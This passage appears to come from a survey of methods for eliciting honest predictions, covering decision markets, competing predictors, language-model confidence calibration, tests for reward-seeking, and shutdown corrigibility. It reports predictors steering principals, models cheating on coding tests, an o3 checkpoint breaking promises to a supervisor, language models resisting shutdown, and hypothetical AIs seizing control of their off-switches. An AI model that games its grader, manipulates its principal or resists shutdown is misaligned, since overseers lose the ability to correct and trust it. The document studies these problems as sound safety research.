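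Chen and colleagues designed this rule for *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders forecast the result of each action, the principal uses the final forecasts to choose an action, and the market cancels all bets on the others. A trader's score is the improvement over the previous forecast. In Chen and colleagues' example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%, while a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports these beliefs, the manager hires B and the trader scores nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the trader raises A to 70% but lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A, and the trader's expected Brier score for correcting A's forecast is 0.1² = 0.01. With divided scores, the trader would still expect 0.01 for A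 but would lose an expected 0.15² = 0.0225 for misreporting B.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the rule into securities that people can trade. Each security pays 1/d(a) dollars if the principal takes action a and a particular outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. For an action with a 10% chance of being taken and a 30% chance of success, a security on success pays $10 and is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $10 = $0.30, so its price matches the probability of success. Traders don't need to know d(a) when they forecast, as long as they trust the principal to give every action some chance.

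### The cost of randomising

The manager has to be willing to hire the developer who looks slower. Chen and colleagues admit that this isn't credible, since managers prefer faster developers. They also prove that this willingness is unavoidable if the principal wants honesty to be strictly best for every action. When an action has no chance of being taken, a predictor's expected score is the same whatever it believes about that action, so the score can't reward it for reporting one belief over another.

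Making bad actions very unlikely has a drawback, because the scores for those actions become larger in magnitude when they are taken. In the table's example, suppose an honest predictor reports 25% for action 2, the principal happens to take it, and it succeeds. Dividing the log score of −1.39 by the action's 10% probability gives −13.9. If the probability were 1%, the result would be −139. The expected score stays the same, but the difference would matter to a risk-averse predictor and to a principal who has to pay out large positive scores.

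Chen and colleagues show how to find the smallest hiring probabilities a budget allows. Suppose the developer market opens at 50% for both developers and closes at 70% for A and 80% for B, with traders paid by the log score. Before dividing by the hiring probabilities, the most the manager could owe is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for A and ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for B. With a budget of 10, the manager must give A at least a 3.4% chance of being hired and B at least 4.7%. The manager can therefore hire B 96.6% of the time and A 3.4% of the time. Reducing A's chance to 0.34% would take a budget of 100.

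AI developers are in a better position than the manager because their software can commit to a random choice, and a bad action in a simulator does no harm. Simulated learners also respond to the rule roughly as the theory predicts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, had several agents forecast the hidden types of two urns, each using private clues and the previous agent's report, before a principal picked an urn. With random choices and divided scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent given all the clues. When the principal always picked the better-looking urn, the agents began to manipulate the principal, although its decisions were often still surprisingly good.

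In a later paper, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer propose a way to avoid randomising, in which the principal scores forecasts against private information it already holds. For example, a company choosing between two products might ask experts to predict the results of a confidential customer survey it has already run. Its choice can't change those results, so it can launch the product that looks best. But because the experts are rewarded for predicting the survey, the method is only useful if the survey is a good guide to the product's success.

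### Paying for results

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also describes a different kind of advice, in which a single expert who shares the decision maker's interests recommends an action. The simplest way to align their interests is to pay the expert a fixed share of what the decision maker receives. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, an expert who receives the full amount expects 0.5 from action 1 and 0.25 from action 2, so lying to bring about action 2 halves the expected payment.

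A fixed share doesn't give the expert any reason to say how good action 1 is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, fix this by selling shares at a rising price. For positive utilities, one such rule pays

m × u − ½m²,

where m is the utility the expert predicts and u is the utility the principal actually gets. The expert in effect buys m shares, with the price of each extra bit of a share rising steadily from 0 to m. An expert who thinks a full share is worth 0.5 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.5, which reveals that belief. The expected payment is then ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, compared with 0.031 for recommending action 2 and predicting 0.25.

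Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, the principal can strictly elicit only the outcome's expected utility this way. If two sets of outcomes have the same expected utility, the expert must expect the same payment for reporting either. If the principal also rewarded accuracy about the variance, or about the chance of a particular outcome, the expert would have a reason to recommend actions for which these are easy to predict.

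When the principal consults several experts, it must not let any of them bet against its project, since an expert who did so would profit from bad advice. It also can't generally pay experts according to how much they change its mind, though paying this way is one of the attractions of ordinary prediction markets. Even an expert whose information turns out to be worthless can expect some payment.

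### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues get more out of the expert by assuming that the principal knows something about the choice in advance. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some known amount Δ. Their Theorem 4 says that the principal can pay

u + Δ × s,

where s is a strictly proper score, also between 0 and 1, for the prediction about the chosen action. The accuracy bonus is never more than Δ, and a worse action always loses more than Δ in utility, so the predictor still prefers the best action. Once that action is settled, only a true prediction about it gets the highest expected payment.

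In the running example, the two actions differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. If the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the expected total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for honesty and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41 for the lie.

The rule can fail if the principal is wrong about the gap. If action 2 instead gives a guaranteed utility of 0.48, the actions differ by only 0.02, and steering the principal to action 2 yields 0.48 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, which is more than 0.65. This is why Theorem 4 doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose result allows for actions that are nearly tied.

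All these payments require the principal to measure its utility after the action. Hudson objects that utility is often hard to specify, and that an outcome can change the principal's preferences or its ability to report them. For example, if Bob's final ratings determine the payment, a predictor gains by helping to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Someone training on predicted reward could score the predictor in proportion to the reward the agent receives. But the predictor would then benefit from any increase in that reward, including when the agent gets it by hacking or by avoiding shutdown. That would bring back a motive that training on hypothetical reward is meant to remove.

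### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's solution doesn't require a measure of utility. The principal asks two or more predictors about every action, takes one action, and gives each predictor

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the prediction about the action taken. These scores always add up to zero. An unpredictable action lowers everyone's ordinary score, so if the predictors are equally accurate, none of them gains from moving to a more predictable one.

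The principal also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. Under the *optimistic* rule, it believes the most favourable prediction for each action and takes the action that looks best. The table shows the running example with two predictors, both of which report the true 25% for action 2.

| Reports for action 1 | Action taken | Predictor 1's expected score | Predictor 2's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
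| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% and 50% | 1 | **−0.223** | +0.223 |
| 20% and 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor lies, the principal believes the other, so the lie no longer changes the principal's choice. The liar also loses 0.223, whereas a single predictor would have gained 0.131 by lying.

If both predictors lie, neither is penalised. But if either one switched to the truth, the principal would take action 1 and the honest predictor would gain 0.223. The pair of lies is therefore not an *equilibrium*, which is a set of reports where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

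Hudson proves the general result along these lines. A predictor that is honest about every action can't expect less than zero, whichever action the principal takes. Since the scores add up to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. Two kinds of lie could still lead to the wrong action, and Hudson rules both out:

- **Making a bad action look best.** Suppose both predictors report 60% for action 2. If one of them switches to the true 25%, the optimistic principal still believes the other and takes action 2, and the honest predictor gains 0.253.
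- **Making the best action look bad.** If anyone understates the best action, a rival can report the truth about it, which makes the principal take it and gives the rival a positive score.

In every equilibrium, the principal therefore takes the best action, and all the predictions about that action are true.

In Hudson's example, a patient in an intensive care unit has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is easier to predict without the care, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 instead of 0.16. A lone predictor therefore does best by falsely predicting that extra care would make death even more likely, which leads the unit to withhold it. If one of two competing predictors does this, the unit believes the other and gives the care, and the predictor that gave the false prediction gets a heavily negative score.

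Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum in this way, so developers are unlikely to end up with the right incentives by accident.

### Predictions about actions not taken

Someone who trains an agent on predicted reward wants accurate predictions for several candidate actions, including those the agent doesn't take. Competition between predictors limits errors in these predictions but doesn't remove them. If one predictor misreports the outcome of an untaken action badly enough, its rival can gain by making that action look attractive so that the principal takes it.

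For instance, suppose one predictor reports 1% for action 2 under the log score. By reporting 51%, the rival can get the principal to take action 2 and expect to gain about 0.46, even though its own report is also false. If the first predictor reports 10% instead, the rival would lose by doing this, so the false 10% report can persist. Under the Brier score, even a report of 0% can persist in this example.

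The principal can do better by randomising over some of the actions. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the principal randomises, every prediction about an action with some chance of being taken is true in equilibrium, and the principal takes each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth. One condition is that making an action look better never causes the principal to rule it out.

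Unlike in a decision market, the principal never has to risk a disastrous action. It can assign zero probability to any action it would reject if it knew the truth, and it doesn't need to divide the scores by probabilities. However, the predictions about rejected actions may still be false, which is a serious gap if we want to predict the outcome of an action nobody should try.

### What the predictors know

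The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which is the most doubtful part of the theory. Suppose two predictors both know that action 1 succeeds 60% of the time. One also knows that action 2 succeeds only 10% of the time, but the other wrongly believes it succeeds 70% of the time. The optimistic principal takes action 2. The better-informed predictor can't prevent this by telling the truth, and it expects to outscore its rival by 0.79 when action 2 is taken.

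If the principal averages the reports instead, the better-informed predictor can gain by lying. Honest reports average 40% for action 2, so the principal would stay with action 1. If the better-informed predictor reports 51%, the average rises to 60.5%, the principal takes action 2, and that predictor still expects to beat its rival by 0.41. Hudson proves that averaging works for two predictors with the same information, as long as the principal's preferences meet a condition that every expected-utility maximiser meets.

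Hudson thinks the assumption is less worrying when both predictions come from the same model. An agent's critic could meet this condition by competing against a copy of itself.

### Testing the competition

Hudson tested competition on the small networks that had learned to steer a simulated principal. The principal chose among eight actions, with eight possible outcomes. Eight numbers described the situation, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The principal used a *softmax* rule, which gives every action some chance of being chosen but favours those with higher predicted utility. As before, training deliberately accounted for how each prediction affected the principal's choice.

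Hudson tried two forms of competition. In the exact form, the network competed against a frozen copy of its current self, which made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model. With both forms, accuracy kept improving on the chosen actions and across all eight, while networks trained without competition became less accurate overall. The principal's utility also kept rising with competition, and Hudson reports that both differences were statistically significant.

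It is easy to see why the exact form works. The predictor's expected score is

Σₐ d(a) × S(a).

Changing the predictions can affect this sum through the probabilities d(a) or the scores S(a). When the predictor is scored against an identical copy of itself, every S(a) is zero, so changing the probabilities has no immediate benefit. Training can improve the expected score only by making the predictions more accurate.

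A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson compared both forms of competition with ordinary training, which ignores the effect of predictions on the principal's choice. The exact form worked about as well as ordinary training, since the two adjust the network in nearly the same way. The dropout form removed the manipulation faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility for the principal. Only its advantage over ordinary training was statistically significant. Hudson speculates that when predictions differ slightly, training rewards the more accurate one for getting its action chosen, which may help remove learned manipulation.

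The results changed little when Hudson averaged the predictions, used the Brier score, added more predictors, trained the networks on historical data first, or restricted the principal to actions with above-median utility. Still, the environment was tiny, and the networks had no private information beyond the differences that dropout created.

The experiments suggest that competition against an exact copy would add little for a critic trained in the ordinary way on squared error. Competition should matter more when a predictor receives its score as a reinforcement learning reward, or when developers keep whichever predictor has the best record.

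### Is competition better than paying for results?

In an online discussion of an early version of the proposal, Caspar Oesterheld questioned whether competition gains much. A principal with two predictors can give them separate jobs. One recommends an action and gets a share of the resulting utility, while the other predicts the outcome of that action and gets an ordinary proper score. This elicits the best action and a full prediction of its outcome, even if the predictors have different information.

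Hudson replied that competition doesn't require anyone to specify the principal's utility function. A developer who could specify it properly could train an AI system to maximise it without asking for predictions. Hudson also thought it safer for people to choose an action after seeing its predicted outcomes than for a formula to effectively determine the action.

Oesterheld was not convinced, because a principal that rewards results only has to judge the one outcome that occurs, while a principal that chooses between predictions has to compare large sets of possible outcomes. People may find this harder, and predictors gain from finding actions whose predicted outcomes look good to people. A predictor rewarded for results can also report full predictions for people to choose from, so Oesterheld saw no advantage for competition on that point.

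He accepted that competition also works for a principal who doesn't maximise expected utility, such as one who wants the action with the least bad worst case, but he didn't think this advantage very important.

Oesterheld's points are strong where people can easily judge results and are happy for the predictor to have an incentive to bring about good ones. In training on hypothetical reward, however, the designer distrusts the behavior that received reward encourages. Competition between predictors has an advantage here, because evenly matched predictors gain nothing from higher reward.

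### Scoring only the inaccuracy

When the true probability is q and the predictor reports f, the expected Brier penalty is (f − q)² for inaccuracy plus q(1 − q) for uncertainty. Steering reduces the second part. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the predictor only for the first part, which they call the *performative divergence*. Their Theorem 5 shows that if the original scoring rule is strictly proper and there are forecasts that are correct for the actions that can occur, then only those forecasts minimize the divergence.

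The principal doesn't know q, but can estimate the inaccuracy by applying the same forecast to several cases. If a fraction p̂ of n cases succeed, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first term alone would be too large on average, because p̂ varies by chance. The second term corrects for this. The formula needs at least two cases of each action it scores.

Suppose an honest forecast of 50% is scored on two cases. Half the time, one case succeeds and the other fails, and the estimate is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The other half, both cases have the same result, and the estimate is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, so the average is zero. An honest forecast of 25% also averages zero, so the predictor's expected score is the same for both actions. Individual estimates are noisy, but the noise doesn't change the incentives of a predictor that optimizes only the average.

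In the funder's case, an honest report now receives no penalty, while reporting 20% for the project with a 10% chance of success receives a penalty of (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. The method also works for predictions that influence their own outcome. In the bank example where 60% is the only self-consistent forecast, it receives no penalty, while a forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, however, they all score equally well, including the ones that cause a run.

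The same correction works for predicted return if the second term is the sample variance divided by n. An honest prediction of 2.5 for the gridworld's direct path would then have an expected penalty of zero instead of 55, which would remove the predictor's incentive to make the agent stand still.

But the predictor also has no reason to help the principal choose well. In the running example, honesty and the lie about action 1 both have a divergence of zero, because the principal takes action 2 and both reports are true about action 2. The lie is penalised only if the principal sometimes takes action 1. If the principal randomises over every action, honesty is strictly best, and unlike in a decision market, the principal doesn't have to know the probabilities. It does need repeated cases, which are easy to get in a simulator but not for a one-off decision.

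| Remedy | What it elicits | What the principal needs | Main weakness | Effect of the lone 20% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the score by the action's probability | True predictions for every action | Willingness to take any action, and known probabilities | Rare actions make scores very large | Loses 0.223 |
| Pay a share of utility | The best action and its expected utility, or a full prediction for that action if the utility gap is known | A measure of utility | The predictor has a stake in the measured result | Loses 0.25 |
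| Make predictors compete | The best action and a true prediction for it, plus others the principal might take | At least two predictors with the same information | A better-informed predictor can gain from a rival's mistakes | Loses 0.223 |
| Charge only for estimated inaccuracy | True predictions for the actions taken | Several outcomes for the same forecast | The predictor doesn't care which action the principal takes | No cost unless the principal sometimes takes action 1 |

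## Asking a language model to predict reward and checking its answers

A scoring rule needs a number to grade, but a language model produces text. Suppose the principal wants a prediction for the gridworld's direct path, which is worth 2.5 to an agent that complies with shutdown requests. There are three ways to get one:

- Ask the model what return it expects and take the number it writes.
- Offer it the answers "0" and "25" and read the probability it gives to each as its next token. If these are 90% and 10%, the prediction is 2.5.
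- Record the network's internal activity and train a small extra output, called a *probe*, to predict the return from it.

Most research concerns a simpler prediction, the chance that the model's own answer to a question is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this chance equals the expected reward.

### What each number measures

Researchers usually judge such predictions in two ways. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *AUROC* measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a signal can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

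In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. All rows but the last use a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained only to answer correctly.

| Source of the number | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
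| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Stated in words, after calibration training | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A model's stated confidence is the text it has learned to write when asked how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that small instruction-tuned models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the question.

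Answer probability measures how likely the words of the answer are, given everything the model has written so far. A model that reasons before answering has usually reached an answer before it writes the final words, so those words have a probability close to 1 even when they are wrong. This explains the high calibration error in the table. Ranking answers by their probability is still useful, and rescaling can correct some of the overconfidence.

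A probe measures what someone can read from the network, which may include information the model doesn't use. It can also learn patterns that hold only in its training data. This probe's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.38 on other datasets.

Whether to use stated confidence or answer probability remains unsettled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice can depend on how one measures them, even for the same answers.

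### Which number the model acts on

A model can state an accurate number that doesn't drive its choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects choices by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an extra option to abstain. Its rescaled answer probability from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models they analysed, even though stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probability did.

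Kumaran and colleagues then intervened inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found the average difference in its internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. So the model uses an internal signal of confidence. They call the two outward measures "lossy readouts" of this signal, meaning that each loses some information.

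A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to its predictions. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Probes predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. A principal who wants to know what a model expects should therefore collect more than one kind of estimate and investigate disagreements between them.

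### Training for calibration

Ordinary training on correctness gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

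p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to give up accuracy for calibration.

This doesn't work with every scoring rule, or with the Brier penalty alone. The table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence.

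| Chance the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | **0.81** | −0.09 | **0.57** |

With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. The same incentive to make outcomes predictable leads a predictor to steer a principal. Adding the log score to correctness only partly fixes this, because a deliberately wrong answer still scores better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

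RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The method is less dependable than these results suggest. On datasets unlike the training data, the HotpotQA model's calibration error was still 0.21. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a lightly tuned attempt at the same kind of training on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that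 this training can fail because it learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If the model never writes "60%", training cannot reinforce that answer. Teaching the 14-billion-parameter model to state its probe's score instead reduced the error to 0.031 on familiar questions.

RLCR poses a further difficulty for training on hypothetical reward because it rewards the model for results. Since y² = y, the RLCR reward equals 2qy − q², which is twice Oesterheld and Conitzer's payment for a predicted utility of q and an actual utility of y. A principal who doesn't want to give the model a stake in measured reward should fix the action before asking for the prediction, then score only the prediction.

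### Predicting its own behaviour

To predict its return in a hypothetical situation, a model must predict how it would go on to behave in that situation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the related task of predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change their response.

They made the labels by experiment:

1. The model answered many prompts, mostly from real conversations, several times each.
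2. An investigating model picked out unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt to test possible causes, and sampled new responses.
3. If an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, the claim that it mattered counted as true. If the change was at most 15 points, the claim counted as false. They dropped cases in between.
4. The model then saw its original response and a description of the edit, and had to say whether the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points.

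In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the correct answer for that edit was yes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 such claims about themselves. They then asked each model whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer, a kind of question absent from training. The hint was either the user's opinion about a personal dispute or a cue pointing to one option in a multiple-choice question. Each cell shows how often the model said yes when the hint mattered, then how often it did so when the hint didn't matter.

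| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost every time and the large one almost never. Training improved both, though the large model still missed most of the hints that mattered. Both also improved on new investigations, including ones based on simulated safety audits, where their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

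So a trained model did about as well as a capable outsider that had only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other to check whether the models used private knowledge of themselves. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it. Hudson may still be right that the agent's own critic can use the actor's information, but this result gives no reason to expect that a model's written answers can too.

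Three tools for interpreting the network's activity also failed to improve Opus 4.8's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

The training labels also go out of date, because they describe the model before training and each update can change its behaviour. In one run, an extra penalty for departing from the original model kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, though its predictions got no better. An agent that is supposed to keep learning can't be held fixed in this way, so its principal would have to run new experiments as it changes.

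### When the model may be seeking the reward it predicts

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a *reward-seeking* model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want.

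They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then tends to use the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than OpenAI's leadership.

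Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise this as a test. In one such test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases but did poorly on the model trained to please users.

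They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. During the run, the model sided more and more with the grader on coding style. Its preferences changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other. In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task.

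| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke the promise | Late checkpoint broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. In one, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The experiments mostly use short coding tasks, and the o3 results come from a single run, so we can't tell from these results how strong the tendency is in released models. But they show that beliefs about reward can strongly affect what a model does.

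Højmark and colleagues' results suggest a problem with asking models to predict their reward, although they didn't ask models to do this. The prediction is an output that a grader may score. If the grader compares it with what happens, using a proper scoring rule, a reward-seeking model has reason to be accurate. If the hypothetical will never occur, the model does best by giving the answer it predicts the grader will score highest. If the prediction itself serves as the model's reward and nothing checks it, the model does best by giving the highest number allowed.

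Their method could also help test a reward predictor. A principal could give the model a new belief about the grader and see whether its stated predictions change along with its behaviour. If only the behaviour changes, the model is not acting on its stated predictions.

### A procedure for checking predictions

The principal can combine these lessons with random trials:

1. Record the model's prediction for every candidate action, and only then draw the episodes in which to carry out the hypothetical. In the gridworld, this means running some simulated episodes in which the agent refuses every shutdown request.
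2. Group predictions of similar size and plot each group's average prediction against the average return. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.
3. Within each kind of situation, check whether the actions with higher predictions actually bring higher returns.
4. Check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, including answers about hypotheticals that nobody carries out.

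The third step is necessary because a predictor can pass the second perfectly and still recommend the wrong action. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a bug or rewrite the faulty code, and gets a reward of 1 if the fix works. Half the bugs are small and half are large.

| Kind of bug | Patch works | Rewrite works |
|---|---|---|
| Small | **90%** | 70% |
| Large | 10% | **50%** |
| Average | 50% | **60%** |

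A predictor that ignores bug size gives every patch a 50% chance of success and every rewrite a 60% chance. These predictions match the observed success rates, so its calibration error is zero, even if the principal plots patches and rewrites separately. But it ranks the two actions wrongly for every small bug. An agent trained on its predictions always rewrites and succeeds 60% of the time, whereas patching small bugs and rewriting the rest would succeed 70% of the time.

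The next table compares this predictor with two others, assuming the principal tries both actions equally often on both kinds of bug.

| Predictor | Calibration error | AUROC | Success of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the size of the bug | 0 | 0.55 | 60% |
| Reports half the true chance | 0.275 | 0.83 | **70%** |
| Swaps the two predictions for small bugs | 0.10 | 0.78 | 60% |

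The worst-calibrated predictor produces the best agent, because halving every prediction doesn't change which action has the higher prediction. Halving would matter if the agent's objective added the prediction to another reward. A high AUROC isn't enough to produce a good agent, because the predictions must also rank the actions correctly for each bug. The predictor that swaps the small-bug predictions gets an AUROC of 0.78, mostly by predicting higher reward for small bugs, which are easier.

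Comparing actions within each situation takes more data than plotting overall calibration. With 100 trials of each action on small bugs, the measured difference of 20 points has a standard error of 5.5 points. With ten trials of each, the standard error is 17 points, and the principal could easily rank the actions in the wrong order.

Consistency tests require fewer resources and also work for actions too dangerous to try. Rewording a question should not change the prediction. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that their calibrated model's totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on other datasets.

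Predictions under different hypotheticals should also be consistent with each other. The gridworld's direct path has a 90% chance of a shutdown request, so the predicted return for an agent that complies should be a tenth of the prediction for one that refuses. Predictions of 2.5 and 24.8 meet this condition. If the predictions are 10 and 24.8, at least one must be wrong, and the principal can detect the error without letting the agent refuse a shutdown request.

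Passing doesn't show that the answers are right, since answers of 5 and 50 would pass too. The principal also has to repeat all these checks during training, because an agent that optimises the predictions will move towards actions that earlier trials hardly covered.

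## Building a goal from predicted reward: an agent that accepts being changed

An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of that goal if it keeps pursuing it than if it lets somebody change it. Hudson quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A competent agent therefore has a reason to resist *updates*, which are goal changes or shutdowns that the principal requests through an agreed channel.

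Principals need to be able to update an agent because they can give it the wrong goal. In Hudson's example, a developer rewards an AI for responses that users approve of and finds out after release that it flatters them too much. An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from good training examples, and principals sometimes change their minds. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with corrections from its creators despite the default incentive to resist them.

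*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. The paper proposes a way to test for such resistance.

### Why simple rewards and penalties fail

In Hudson's gridworld, an agent penalised for refusing shutdown requests detours to the button that disables them, because the detour is worth 20.2 and complying on the direct path is worth 2.5.

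Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown also fails, unless the reward exactly equals the value of carrying on. Suppose a request arrives when the agent is three steps from the target, so that carrying on is worth 0.95³ × 32, or 27.4. If the reward for shutdown is 20, the agent does better by refusing. If it is 40, the agent would rather be shut down than finish, so when no request arrives it has a reason to wait for one.

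In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends the extreme version, in which the AI's goal is its own shutdown. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this a less serious problem.

*Utility indifference* means giving an agent that is changed exactly the value it would have had from carrying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people guarding an AI with explosives, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the explosives or of the person with the detonator, so Armstrong wants to make it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for an agent with a switch that changes its goal: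 the agent should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent people from pressing it, and should not want to cause them to press it.

The details are hard to get right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the reward for shutdown equals what the agent expects to receive once it has reached a state where people can switch it off. The agent can still have a reason to avoid such states, or to turn itself into an agent without an off-switch. Another problem, which Hudson takes from Soares and colleagues, is that the agent gains by manipulating its own beliefs. If it convinces itself that continuing is worth 3,200 instead of 27.4, it will receive 3,200 when it is shut down.

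Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to make sure that people can shut down other agents it creates. *Human Control* (2023) proves that the method works under certain conditions, but one of those conditions is that people can still shut down everything the agent has built.

### Building the goal in four steps

Hudson's corrigibility transformation also gives the agent the reward it would expect without updates. But it gives this reward for every action, whether or not a request arrives, and before the action has any effect. The construction has four steps.

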